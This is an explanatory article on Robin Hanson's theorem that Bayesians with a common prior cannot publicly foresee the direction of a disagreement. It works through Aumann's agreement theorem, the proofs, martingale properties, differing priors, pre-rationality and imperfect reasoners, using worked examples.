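# Hanson's theorem that disagreement is unpredictable among Bayesians

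## What did Hanson prove, and how does it differ from Aumann's theorem?

Hanson's disagreement theorem concerns Bayesians, idealised reasoners who attach a probability to every possibility and revise those probabilities by the rules of probability whenever they learn something. In *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson proved that when two Bayesians start with the same probabilities, neither can openly tell the other in which direction the other will later disagree. His result builds on *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), in which the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that such Bayesians cannot hold different opinions once each is fully aware of what the other thinks.

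Hanson illustrates his result with the weather. A speaker says that it will probably rain tomorrow, and adds that in an hour the listener will probably think it won't. Two Bayesians with the same starting probabilities could not have this exchange, though it would sound normal between friends. If the speaker expects the listener to lean towards dry weather because the listener knows something that points that way, the speaker should already have lowered their own estimate of the chance of rain. If the speaker instead thinks the listener is missing some evidence of rain, the listener learns from the remark that such evidence exists and takes it into account. The two may still disagree an hour later, but the speaker cannot tell the listener in advance which way their opinions will differ.

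### Estimates, priors and common knowledge

Call the two Bayesians Ann and Ben. Each has an estimate of whatever is in question, meaning the value that agent expects given everything the agent knows. For a yes-or-no question the estimate is a probability. Behind the estimates lies a prior: the probabilities an agent assigns to all possible states of the world before receiving any private information. Aumann and Hanson both assume a common prior, so that Ann's and Ben's estimates can differ only because their information does. (Whether rational people must share a prior is a matter of long dispute.)

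Aumann gave a small example with four equally likely states, which is easier to picture with cards. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and cards 1 and 4 win a prize. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), so her information partition is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Ben learns only whether it is the 4, so his is {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Each also knows the other's partition. Suppose the dealer has drawn the 1. Ann knows the card is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of a prize at 1/2. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he puts it at 1/3.

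Ann and Ben can each work out the other's estimate. Ann knows that the card is low, so she knows that Ben has not seen a 4 and that his estimate is 1/3. Ben knows that Ann's estimate is 1/2 because it would be the same with either of her groups. But he does not know whether Ann knows his estimate. As far as he can tell, the card could be the 3. Ann would then know only that it was in {3, 4}, so she could not tell whether Ben's estimate was 1/3 or whether he had seen the 4 and was certain.

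So Ann and Ben both know the two estimates, but the estimates are not common knowledge. That would require that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. To find what is common knowledge, Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures an ant placed on the true state. It can walk anywhere inside one agent's group and can switch to the other agent's partition at the state where it stands. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every state the ant can reach. Starting from card 1, the ant reaches card 2 through Ann's group, card 3 through Ben's and card 4 through Ann's again, so Ann and Ben have common knowledge only that the card is one of the four.

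### Aumann's theorem and the road to agreement

Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates of the probability of an event are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. The proof uses the set of all states the ant can reach. If Ann's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number in every one of her groups within that set, so that number is also the average over the whole set. The same goes for Ben. Their estimates are then averages of the same quantity over the same states with the same prior, so they must be equal. With the cards, Ann's 1/2 is common knowledge but Ben's 1/3 is not, so their estimates can differ. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that substantial disagreement about an event remains impossible under a weakened version of common knowledge.

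The natural way for estimates to become common knowledge is for people to tell each other. Aumann imagined two people who know nothing about the bias of a coin, and who each privately see one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, it is harder to infer what the other saw from their estimate, and one exchange may not be enough.

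The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982, and restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that if Ann and Ben take turns announcing their current estimates, each revising after hearing the other's, and the number of possible states is finite, they eventually agree. They don't need to give reasons. In the card game, Ann opens with 1/2, and Ben learns nothing from this. Ben answers 1/3, which rules out the 4. If Ann had known only that the card was the 3 or the 4, she would now know it was the 3 and drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben rules out the 3 and revises his estimate to 1/2.

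The agents can agree on a poor estimate. Liang describes a case in which both agents start by announcing 1/2 and can learn nothing more from each other's numbers, although they would have been certain of the answer if they had shared what they had seen. Agreement can also take many rounds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any given number of rounds, two Bayesians can repeat the same conflicting estimates for that many rounds and then suddenly agree.

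Such cases suggest that honest people might go on disagreeing because reaching agreement would take too long. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that he had conjectured this, but found it false when approximate agreement is enough. His full treatment, *The Complexity of Agreement*, proves that however much Ann and Ben each know, their estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The probability is the one they would assign before the conversation starts. For example, they need at most 64 messages to come within a quarter of each other with probability three quarters. The proof tracks the average square of the estimates, which grows as information moves them towards 0 or 1. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, each message raises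 this average by more than δε². Since the average can never exceed 1, this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

In the worst case, exact agreement requires each agent to pass on everything it knows. Approximate agreement may not last, because two estimates that are close at one step may move apart at the next. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, call agreement "brittle" for this reason. They studied agents who tell each other which action they think is best, rather than their probabilities, and constructed games in which lasting agreement takes a number of steps at least proportional to the number of possible observations. Sending the observation itself would take exponentially less communication.

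### Hanson's complaint and his theorem

One of Hanson's complaints about the earlier results was that they could require an enormous number of messages, or an enormous amount of information in a single message. Aaronson's later bound resolves much of this problem, but Hanson's other two complaints still apply.

One complaint is that the theorems describe what he called "the mythical end of a conversation where opinions never change". When Ann announces an estimate and Ben learns something from it, the estimate Ann had becomes common knowledge, but Ben's own has already changed. The announced estimates match the current ones only after the last revision, and few real conversations get that far. The other complaint is that the proofs of convergence hold private information fixed. If Ann and Ben keep making new observations between announcements, their estimates may never converge.

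Hanson worried that all this made the theory hard to test, and a later result supports this worry. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that almost any finite series of announced estimates, however erratic, could open a conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior. (The exception is a series in which one party claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree.) So a transcript of two people contradicting each other for an hour does not prove that either has violated the theory's assumptions. Hanson wanted a result that applied in the middle of a conversation and that someone could violate with a single sentence.

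Hanson's theorem compares Ann's present estimate with Ben's estimate at some later time. Ann's expected disagreement with Ben is her expectation of his later estimate, given what she knows now, minus her own present estimate. In the rain example this is negative, because the speaker expects the listener's later probability of rain to be lower than the speaker's present one.

Hanson assumes finitely many possible states and a common prior that gives each of them some probability. If Ben has been reliably informed by the later time whether Ann's expected disagreement is positive, then it is zero, and this is common knowledge between Ann as she is now and Ben as he will be then. The same holds if Ben learns whether the expected disagreement is negative. This rules out publicly foreseen disagreement, in which Ann tells Ben a non-zero direction and it is still correct after he takes it into account.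 Since only one honest answer is possible, Ben knows in advance what he will hear, and Hanson points out that the announcement therefore carries zero bits of information on average.

Ann's attempt fails in the card example. If the 1 is drawn, her estimate is 1/2 and she knows that Ben's is 1/3. If she tells him that his estimate will stay below hers, he rules out the 3, because she would say this only with a low card. He then moves to 1/2, and the prediction fails. With a high card, she expects his estimate to be above hers on average, because it is 1/3 if the card is the 3 and 1 if it is the 4, which averages 2/3. But if she tells him this, he learns that the card is high and therefore knows exactly which card it is. His estimate goes to either 0 or 1, which averages 1/2, the same as Ann's estimate.

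### How the two theorems differ

Aumann's theorem and Hanson's both assume a common prior. Aumann's also requires both people's exact estimates to be common knowledge, while Hanson's requires this only of the sign of one person's expected disagreement. In Hanson's theorem, Ben's estimate can therefore remain private, and Ann does not have to state hers.

The two theorems also apply at different times. Aumann's compares two estimates held at the same moment, in practice after talking has stopped changing them. Hanson's compares Ann's present estimate with Ben's future one, and it applies at any point in the conversation, including the first sentence. It still holds if Ann and Ben both learn more in the meantime, even at the moment of the announcement. New observations can, however, keep the exchange of estimates from ever reaching the state that Aumann's theorem describes.

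Hanson gets this generality by accepting a weaker conclusion. Aumann's agents end up with the same number, but Hanson's may remain far apart, as Ann at 1/2 and Ben at 0 or 1 do in the last case above. Hanson's theorem rules out only a difference whose direction one of them could have announced beforehand.

### What Ann can still predict

Under Hanson's theorem, Ann can often predict that Ben will move up from his earlier view, but she cannot announce that his later estimate will on average be above, or below, her own current one. The title of Hanson's paper is easy to misread as a claim that nobody can predict how another person's opinion will change.

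An example adapted from Aaronson shows the difference. Ann and Ben are discussing whether anyone will have built a useful quantum computer by 2050. Ben gives it 5%, and Ann replies that she thinks 90%. Aaronson says she should expect Ben to move to 90% on average, not just to 10% or 15% out of politeness. He may land at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. So Ann can predict that Ben will move up a long way, but not which side of 90% he will end up on.

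Ben could not have predicted the movement before hearing Ann. Aaronson (2015) explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that a Bayesian who expected the next piece of news to shift an opinion one way should already have shifted it. From Ben's point of view, his successive estimates form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the present one. Ann can predict the change only because she knows something Ben hasn't heard yet.

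Ann's own expectation of Ben's next estimate need not equal the estimate she has just told him, although Aaronson states the result that way. In the card example, when the 1 is drawn, Ann can announce her 1/2 and still be quite sure that Ben will stay at 1/3, because her announcement gives him no new information. Ben's next estimate does equal hers on average over all the cards with which she would have announced 1/2, which here means all four. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) say more carefully that a person's best "public" estimate of the other's next opinion must equal that person's own current estimate. Ann may foresee that Ben will disagree with her, and in which direction, as long as she keeps that prediction to herself.

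## Why can Bayesians not announce the direction of a disagreement to come?

A small example shows what goes wrong when Ann says her prediction aloud. Ann has evidence on a yes-or-no question that puts her probability of "yes" at 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. Each value was equally likely before she looked. Ben has no evidence of his own. He knows the four possible values and that they were equally likely, but not which one Ann reached, so his probability is their average, 0.5.

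If Ann is at 0.9, she can privately foresee the direction of their disagreement, because Ben will stay 0.4 below her unless somebody tells him something. Suppose she tells him, "After hearing this, you will still be lower than me." Ben has to work out when Ann would say this. If she would say it at both 0.9 and 0.7, he moves to 0.8, and the remark is false when she is at 0.7. If she avoids this by keeping quiet at 0.7, Ben can infer from the remark that she is at 0.9. He then moves to 0.9 himself, so he is no longer lower than her and the remark is false again.

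Making the remark in more cases doesn't help. If Ann would also make it when her estimate is 0.3, Ben moves to about 0.63 on hearing it, so the remark is false in that case. Whichever group of cases she picks, Ben moves to the average of her estimates in that group, which cannot be lower than all of them. Ann can truthfully tell Ben that his estimate is currently lower than hers, but this describes the estimate he had before she spoke, which he revises when he hears her.

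### The proof

In the example, Ben has no evidence of his own, so Ann knows exactly what his estimate will be. In general, she can only form an expectation of it. Hanson writes X for Ann's estimate, Y for Ben's, and Z for Ann's expectation of Y, so her expected disagreement is Z − X. All three can vary from state to state.

The proof adds up these quantities over C, the set of states that Ann and Ben commonly know to be possible. These are the states that the ant described earlier can reach. If the ant can reach one state in a group, it can reach the whole group, so C consists of complete groups whether we use Ann's partition or Ben's.

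Let V be the quantity that Ann and Ben are estimating. Within any one of Ann's groups, X is the average of V, weighted by the prior. Replacing V with X in every state of the group therefore leaves the weighted total unchanged. The same is true of each of her groups in C, so X and V have the same weighted total over C. By the same reasoning with Ben's groups, Y and V have the same total. Finally, Z is the average of Y within each of Ann's groups, so Z and Y have the same total. All four totals are equal, and therefore, writing p for the prior probability of each state,

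Σ p · (Z − X) = 0, summed over all the states in C.

Hanson's Theorem 1 now follows. Suppose it is common knowledge that Z is at least as large as X. Then no term in the sum is negative, and since the terms add up to zero, each must be zero. Every state has a positive prior probability, so Z equals X throughout C, and this too is common knowledge. The same argument works if it is common knowledge that Z is at most X.

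Before anyone speaks in the example, C contains every state, because Ben cannot tell the states apart. Ann's expected disagreement is −0.4 when her estimate is 0.9, −0.2 at 0.7, +0.2 at 0.3 and +0.4 at 0.1. These cancel, as the proof requires. Ann always knows the sign of her expected disagreement, but Ben doesn't, so the sign is not common knowledge and Theorem 1 does not force the expected disagreement to be zero.

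Ann's estimate X is constant within each of her groups, but it can change from one group to the next, and C may contain many groups. So even though Ann knows her own estimate, X cannot in general be treated as a constant and taken outside the sum over C. If it could, her estimate would always equal the average over C. In the example, it would always be 0.5, which is not one of her four possible estimates.

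The proof also shows that Ann's and Ben's estimates have the same average over any event they commonly know. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) uses this fact to rule out patterns of belief that would be possible for each person separately. Suppose two people both start at 1/2. Half the time the first ends up at 0 and the second at 1, and half the time the reverse happens. Each person's later estimates average 1/2, which matches their starting estimate. But whenever the first is at 0, both know that the second is at 1, so their averages over that commonly known event would be 0 and 1. Two people with a common prior therefore can't reach this pattern, whatever evidence they see.

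Hanson assumes finitely many states, but the averaging does not depend on this. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* treats Aumann's theorem in general probability spaces, and Hanson's argument also holds there if one ignores events of probability zero.

### Ann now and Ben later

Hanson extends Theorem 1 to the future by treating one person at two times as two "selves" with different information. Ann's present self has her current partition, and Ben's later self has the partition that results from everything he learns in the meantime, including what Ann tells him. Because Bayesians never forget, Ben's groups can only become smaller. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't require the two partitions to belong to the same moment, so Y can stand for Ben's estimate an hour from now.

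Hanson calls Ben "reliably informed" about something if Ben's information lets him determine it correctly in every possible state, including those that did not occur. For example, if Ann would speak up only when her expected disagreement is negative, Ben must be able to infer from her silence that it is not negative.

Theorem 2 supposes that Ben's later self knows whether Z − X is positive. Ann already knows this, because X and Z depend only on what she knows. Since both of them know the answer in every state, it is common knowledge between Ann now and Ben later. If Z − X were positive, Theorem 1 would imply that it is zero, which is a contradiction. So Z − X is never positive. That is also common knowledge, so Theorem 1 implies that Z − X is exactly zero. The same reasoning applies if Ben learns whether Z − X is negative.

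Real messages can get lost. Cowen and Hanson argue that if people assign only a small chance to this, their difference of opinion must be proportionally small. Suppose in the example that Ann makes her remark only when her estimate is 0.9, and that one message in a hundred gets lost. If Ben hears it, he moves to 0.9. If he hears nothing, he drops to about 0.37, because silence suggests that Ann's estimate is one of the lower values. When Ann is at 0.9, she therefore expects his estimate to average about 0.895, so she can truthfully say that it will on average be lower than hers, but only by about half a percentage point.

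### Does a commitment to tell remove the disagreement?

The announcement carries no information, so Hanson infers that making it has no effect. He suggests that Ann's commitment to tell the sign is what eliminates the disagreement.

Committing to a report that is the same in every state cannot eliminate an expected disagreement. Such a report does not change Ben's partition, so in every state his later estimate is what it would have been without the report. Ann's expectation of that estimate is therefore unchanged too. If her expected disagreement is zero with the report, it was already zero without it.

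Ann cannot keep the commitment where there is an expected disagreement. Suppose that in the example she promises to tell Ben whether his estimate will be above hers once he has heard her answer. By Theorem 2, the only answer she could always give honestly is "no". If she says "no" whatever her evidence, Ben learns nothing and his estimate stays at 0.5. Her answer is then false when her own estimate is 0.3 or 0.1.

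Ann could instead promise to tell Ben repeatedly how his latest estimate compares with hers. If her estimate is 0.9, she first tells him that his is lower, and he moves to 0.8. She then tells him that his is still lower, and he moves to 0.9, which closes the gap. Each announcement gives him one bit of information, since he thought "lower" and "higher" equally likely, and this information is what removes the disagreement. More generally, Ann can keep announcing the sign of her expected disagreement as it stood just before she spoke. With finitely many states, these announcements can split Ben's groups only a finite number of times. Once no further split is possible, Ben already knows the sign in every state, so by Theorem 2 it is zero.

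### Aumann's theorem and a person's own future estimates

Aumann's theorem is a special case of Theorem 1. If Ben's estimate is common knowledge, it has the same value throughout C, so Ann's expectation of it is that value, and Z equals Y. If Ann's estimate is also common knowledge, then so is the difference between the two estimates, including its sign. By Theorem 1, the difference is therefore zero.

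Cowen and Hanson note that two people's estimates must be equal if both are mutually aware that one estimate is at least as high as the other, even if they don't know the exact numbers. The estimates have the same total over C, so if X is never below Y on C, it can't be above Y anywhere on C either.

In another special case, Ann's own later self takes Ben's place. Because Ann forgets nothing, her later self knows everything she knows now, including her present estimate and expectation. The later self is therefore reliably informed without anyone announcing anything, and Theorem 2 implies that Ann cannot expect her later estimate to differ on average from her present one.

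The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this rule. The current probability of a hypothesis is the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. In the example, if Ben learned only whether Ann's probability is above or below 0.5, he would move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and the average of the two is his current 0.5.

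This rule is stricter than the one for Ben's estimates because it applies even to Ann's private expectations. She will still have all her present information later, whereas Ben may never get it.

### The average direction and the likelier one

"Direction" in Hanson's theorem means the sign of the average difference between one person's later estimate and the other's present one, which need not be the more likely direction. Suppose Ann has told Ben that she gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and Ben is about to look up whether it is true. His estimate will become 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Ann can therefore tell him that he will probably end up above her present estimate. Yet the average of his later estimate is still 0.9, because a 0.9 chance of ending up 0.1 above her estimate balances a 0.1 chance of ending up 0.9 below it.

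Taken literally, Hanson's rain example is also consistent with the theorem. Suppose that two Bayesians, Ann and Ben, both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6, and that Ben will see a weather bulletin within the hour. The bulletin has a 0.7 chance of lowering his probability to 0.45 and a 0.3 chance of raising it to 0.95, for an average of 0.6. Ann can therefore say that it will probably rain tomorrow, and that in an hour Ben will probably think it won't. Her remark conflicts with the theorem only if she means that Ben's later probability of rain will be lower than hers on average.

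The later time also has to be fixed in advance. Pruss (2023) retells a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which a cable installer will arrive after 8:00 and no later than 16:00. Suppose Ben thinks morning and afternoon equally likely. However early the installer comes, there will be a moment after 8:00 when he has not yet come. By then Ben will have ruled out part of the morning but none of the afternoon. Ben can therefore be certain beforehand that his probability for the afternoon will at some point rise above 1/2.

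But he cannot name a time at which his estimate will be higher on average. Suppose that all arrival times are equally likely. At 10:00, there is a 1/4 chance that the installer has already come, which makes the probability of an afternoon arrival 0. Otherwise the probability is 2/3, so the average is still 1/2. The certain rise also depends on Ben revising his estimate continuously. If he revised it only once an hour, the installer might arrive before the first revision.

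### Why exchanged estimates form a martingale

One person's successive estimates form a martingale, and so do the estimates that two Bayesians with a common prior announce to each other in turn. Aaronson shows this by imagining an eavesdropper, Eve, who knows the prior but has no evidence except the announcements. When Ben announces 1/3, Eve's estimate becomes 1/3 as well. She doesn't know what Ben has seen, but everything he could have seen that is consistent with his announcement would lead him to estimate 1/3. The announcements therefore match Eve's successive estimates, whoever makes them, so they form a martingale too.

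The card game illustrates this. After Ann starts by saying 1/2, Ben will say 1/3 if the card is the 1, 2 or 3, and 1 if it is the 4, an average of 1/2 across the four cards. If he says 1/3, Ann will next say 1/2 if the card is the 1 or 2, and 0 if it is the 3, an average of 1/3 across the three remaining cards. Both averages use Eve's probabilities, since Ann and Ben each know more than she does.

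Writers often call such a sequence a random walk, including Cowen and Hanson and the contributors to *Aumann agreement*, a reference page on the rationality forum LessWrong. In the strict sense, the steps of a random walk are independent of each other, as they are in a conversation described in the blog post *A Model Disagreement*. Two Bayesians estimate the sum of many independent clues, each zero on average. They take turns seeing a new clue and reporting an estimate. Each new report is the other person's last report plus the new clue. A speaker gives no weight to their own earlier report because the other person has already taken it into account.

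Probabilities cannot behave like this indefinitely, because they have to stay between 0 and 1. They can also drift in one direction for a long time. *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2021) describes someone who repeatedly tests a machine to find out whether it can fail. Suppose Ben gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine can never fail, and 0.95 that it will pass the next test. A pass would raise the first probability to about 0.947, and a failure would reduce it to zero. His estimate keeps rising as long as the machine keeps passing, but the expected change at each step is zero because there is a small chance that the machine will fail.

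The martingale property therefore restricts the average of all the announcements that might come next, while a single transcript shows only the ones that were made. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give an example in which two Bayesians announce 1/4 four times between them, and the next announcement is 3/4. Someone who had heard only the announcements up to then would have given a one-third chance to hearing 3/4 next and a two-thirds chance to hearing zero. Weighted by these chances, the average is 1/4, so the jump is consistent with a martingale.

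Di Tillio and his co-authors studied endless conversations in which two people both announce their estimates in every round. They found that if the two have a common prior, picking one announcement from each round, in any pattern, must give a series that could be a single Bayesian's successive estimates. Such a series converges with probability one. Suppose one person says 2/3 in every round and the other says 1/3. Each series is consistent on its own, but alternating between them gives a series that jumps between 2/3 and 1/3 forever. These two people therefore do not have a common prior, although no finite part of their conversation could prove it.

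## What happens when priors differ or reasoning is imperfect?

Suppose Ann and Ben have no evidence on a yes-or-no question. Ann's prior probability for "yes" is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. Each knows the other's prior, and both are about to see the result of an imperfect test. Ann tells Ben, "After the test, your probability will on average still be lower than mine is now." She is right, and her prediction remains right after Ben hears it. He already knew she would expect this, and he attributes her confidence to a prior he doesn't share, so her remark gives him no reason to change his probability.

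Hanson's proof fails when priors differ because it weights every total by the same prior. Ben's estimates have the same total as the quantity he is estimating when both are weighted by his prior, but a lower total when both are weighted by Ann's, so the disagreements she expects no longer have to cancel out. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2009) model people with differing priors who can still disagree after communicating until everyone's beliefs are public.

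### How far Ann expects Ben to move

Ann does expect the test to bring Ben closer to her. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that each side expects evidence to move the other's belief towards its own prior, and expects better evidence to move it further.

Suppose the test is right 65% of the time. A "yes" result would raise Ben's probability from 0.2 to about 0.32, and a "no" would lower it to about 0.12. Ben thinks "no" is more likely, and he expects his probability after the test to average 0.2, as the martingale property requires. Ann agrees about how he would react to each result, but she gives "yes" a 0.59 chance, so she expects his probability to average about 0.24.

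If the test is right 90% of the time, Ben's estimate would move to about 0.69 after a "yes" or 0.03 after a "no". Ann gives "yes" a 0.74 chance, so she expects his estimate to average about 0.52, still well below her 0.8. She would expect it to average 0.8 only if the test were perfect, because his estimate would then move to 1 or 0.

Ben's expectations mirror Ann's. He expects the 90% test to lower her estimate to about 0.48 on average, while his own still averages 0.2. So both expect the gap between them to shrink from 0.6 to about 0.28, because each expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own.

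A particular result can still widen the gap between them. If Ann had started at 0.1 and Ben at 0.01, a "yes" from the 90% test would take them to 0.5 and about 0.08, widening the gap from 0.09 to about 0.42. Neither expects the gap to widen on average, because "no" is more likely and would leave them both close to zero.

With more than two possible answers, the theorem needs two conditions. Higher test results must point towards higher answers, and the ratio of Ben's prior probability to Ann's must change in only one direction as the answers get higher. Without the condition on priors, Ann can expect Ben's revised estimate to move past hers. Suppose a repair will take one, two or three days. Ann gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 1.8 days. Ben gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, for an average of 2.1. A mechanic will tell them only whether the repair will take three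 days. If it won't, Ben's estimate drops to 1.2 days, because he thinks two days unlikely. Ann therefore expects his estimate to average 1.56 days, and she can announce that, on average, it will move from above hers to below it.

Kartik and colleagues also apply their theorem to people who share a prior when one of them has private evidence. If such evidence had moved Ann to 0.8 while Ben remained at 0.2, she would make exactly the same predictions about his reaction to an independent test as if their priors differed. But with a shared prior, her confidence is evidence to him, so telling him about it would change his belief before the test begins.

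### What people expect of each other

Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested these expectations on 603 people in the United States. They used twelve factual statements, including that rhino horn is made of keratin and that foreign aid made up more than 10% of the 2023 federal budget. One group gave their own probabilities before and after seeing a signal that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Later participants saw a statement, an earlier group's starting probability and the signal's accuracy, but not the signal itself. They predicted that group's average probability after the signal, and could win a bonus for accuracy.

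When the predictor and the earlier group started within five percentage points of each other, the predictions stayed close to the starting point, roughly as the martingale property requires. The average difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero with the 65% signal and was about five points with the 90% signal.

Where the starting points differed, participants expected the signal to pull the others towards them, as the theorem of Kartik and colleagues predicts. But their expectations depended too little on the signal's accuracy. They expected the 65% signal to narrow the gap by about 12 points and the 90% signal by about 17, whereas a Bayesian in the example of Ann and Ben would expect about 4 and 32. For politically charged statements, accuracy made essentially no difference to how much narrowing participants expected.

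Agranov and Detkova trace this mainly to how people thought others would react to a given signal. For every 10 points by which the correct Bayesian answers differed, people's own revised probabilities differed by about 6 points, and the ones they predicted for others differed by about 4. So participants underreacted to evidence and expected others to underreact even more.

The experiment tests the martingale idea rather than Hanson's theorem, because nobody announced a predicted disagreement to the other party. The earlier participants had finished days before, so they could not take the predictions into account. A matching starting probability also does not show that two people share a prior in Hanson's sense, since they might have reached the same number from different evidence.

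### Must rational people share a prior?

If rational people can have different priors, publicly foreseen disagreement need not be a sign of irrationality. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Aumann agreed, holding that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior. Hanson (2006) notes in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that the economists Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul did not find this argument compelling.

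The rules of probability constrain how one person's beliefs fit together, but they don't require two people to start with the same prior. It is also unclear what a prior is, since it describes a state of total ignorance that no real person has ever been in. Cowen and Hanson point out that many people take a middle view, in which some differences between priors are rational and others are not.

One defence of common priors is that assuming them doesn't limit which choices we can predict. A decision depends on probabilities multiplied by utilities, the numbers that measure how much each outcome matters to the agent. One can therefore give everyone the same probabilities, adjust their utilities to compensate, and predict the same choices. Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018) rejects this defence because the same adjustment would justify assuming different priors. Besides, thinking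 an outcome unlikely is different from caring little about it.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson's argument starts from the premise that priors have causes, and that beliefs about those causes affect whether a prior is worth keeping. If someone strongly believes that fleas sing, then learns that an experimenter caused this belief by altering their brain, it would seem irrational to go on believing it.

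Standard models cannot represent this kind of reasoning, because everyone in them is always certain of everyone's prior. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which Ann does not yet know which priors she and Ben will get. Her beliefs at that stage, called her pre-prior, assign probabilities to combinations of facts about the world and priors for the two of them. Ben also has a pre-prior, which may differ from hers.

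The crucial premise is a condition that Hanson calls pre-rationality. Ann's prior must be what she would get by taking her pre-prior and updating on the fact that she and Ben received these particular priors. If q is her pre-prior and p her prior, then for any event E,

q(E | Ann's prior is p and Ben's is p′) = p(E).

Since p′ does not appear on the right-hand side, Ann must believe that once she knows her own prior, Ben's gives her no further information about E. She must also believe that her own prior would have been different only if the facts were likely to be different.

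Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ann's prior probability of an infinite universe is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, and a coin toss decided who got which prior. To be pre-rational, Ann must think the universe is infinite with probability 0.8 if the toss gave her the higher prior, and 0.2 if it gave her the lower one. So she must think the coin was correlated with the size of the universe, and Ben must think it was correlated in the opposite direction. If they accept that the coin had nothing to do with the universe, swapping their priors cannot change the probability that it is infinite, so the two priors must be equal.

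The last premise is that the actual origins of priors resemble this coin toss. Genes may influence how optimistic people are, but the usual rules of inheritance treat siblings symmetrically, and nobody inherits an optimism gene because optimism is warranted. Hanson thinks the same is true of the standard accounts of how children pick up attitudes from adults. He concludes that people who accept such accounts should have common priors. Their knowledge of genetics comes from experience and was not available at the imaginary earlier stage, but the argument still works if every probability is conditional on that knowledge.

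The computer engineer Wei Dai objected with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will give other coins a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 of landing heads. The robot can know this and still obey all the rules of probability. It is not pre-rational, because pre-rationality would require it to believe that the programmer's coin was informative about the other coins. Wei Dai took this to show that pre-rationality requires faith in a rational creator. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* recounts that Hanson denied this and said the point was to consider the information in how one was created.

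Wei Dai also complained that the condition gives no guidance to a robot that fails it. Hanson replied that researchers have to collect constraints on rationality one at a time, and that a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask. But Dai's complaint concerns a narrower case, a robot that is a perfectly good Bayesian with one arbitrary feature. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot, and compares it to a machine that ought to repair itself after a cosmic ray alters its memory. The essay's main objection is that real agents do not have pre-priors. If a pre-prior is just a device for stating the condition, it is unclear why an agent should care about violating that condition.

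Hanson's argument makes a good case against keeping a belief that one knows to be an accident, but it gives weaker support for a common prior. The robot could reasonably settle on 1/2 because it knows both priors it might have received. People rarely know what they would have believed without their genes and upbringing, so two people could each correct for the influences they recognise and still have different priors.

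### Doubt about the message

Suppose Ann and Ben share a prior again, but Ben isn't certain what Ann has told him. In the earlier example of a lost message, a small chance of mishearing allowed only a small foreseen disagreement. Cowen and Hanson apply the same reasoning to doubts about honesty and the meaning of words. Ben's estimate is a weighted average of what he would think if the message were reliable and what he would think if it weren't.

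Strong doubt about whether a speaker is serious permits a much larger disagreement. Suppose Ann's evidence has put her probability at either 0.9 or 0.1, which were equally likely beforehand, and Ben's probability is 0.5. Ann is at 0.9 and tells Ben that he will still be below her after hearing this. Ben thinks she is equally likely to be serious or to be joking, in which case she chose between "below" and "above" at random. He should move to 0.9 if she is serious and stay at 0.5 if she is joking, so he moves only to 0.7. Her announcement is correct, and they disagree by 20 points.

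The theorem therefore puts little limit on people who seriously distrust each other.

### Agents with limited computing power

No human can do all the calculations that Bayesian reasoning requires. Hanson studied agents he calls "Bayesian wannabes", who make errors but want their estimates to be as close as possible to those of a perfect Bayesian. The errors can take any form and can depend on what the agent has seen. Hanson (1998), in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, assumes only that the agents know some easily computed consequences of their errors.

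Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, proves that two agents who reason imperfectly but share a prior can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. To see why in a simplified case, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4. If both had reasoned perfectly, their estimates would have the same average over the states they commonly know to be possible, so the difference of 0.3 must come from their errors. If Ann thinks she makes no error on average, she must think Ben's estimates are 0.3 too low on average. If Ben thinks the same of himself, he must think hers are 0.3 too high on average.

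An agent's average error is the same in every possible state, so private information about which state is the true one is irrelevant to it. Hanson compares the dispute to one between a person who always takes π to be 3.14 and another who always takes it to be 22/7, each knowing the other's method. They do not need more evidence about the world. Similarly, if two jurors share a prior and know that they disagree about a defendant's guilt, Hanson's result implies that they must also disagree about how biased each of them is as a judge of such questions, even if they blame the difference on what each noticed during the trial.

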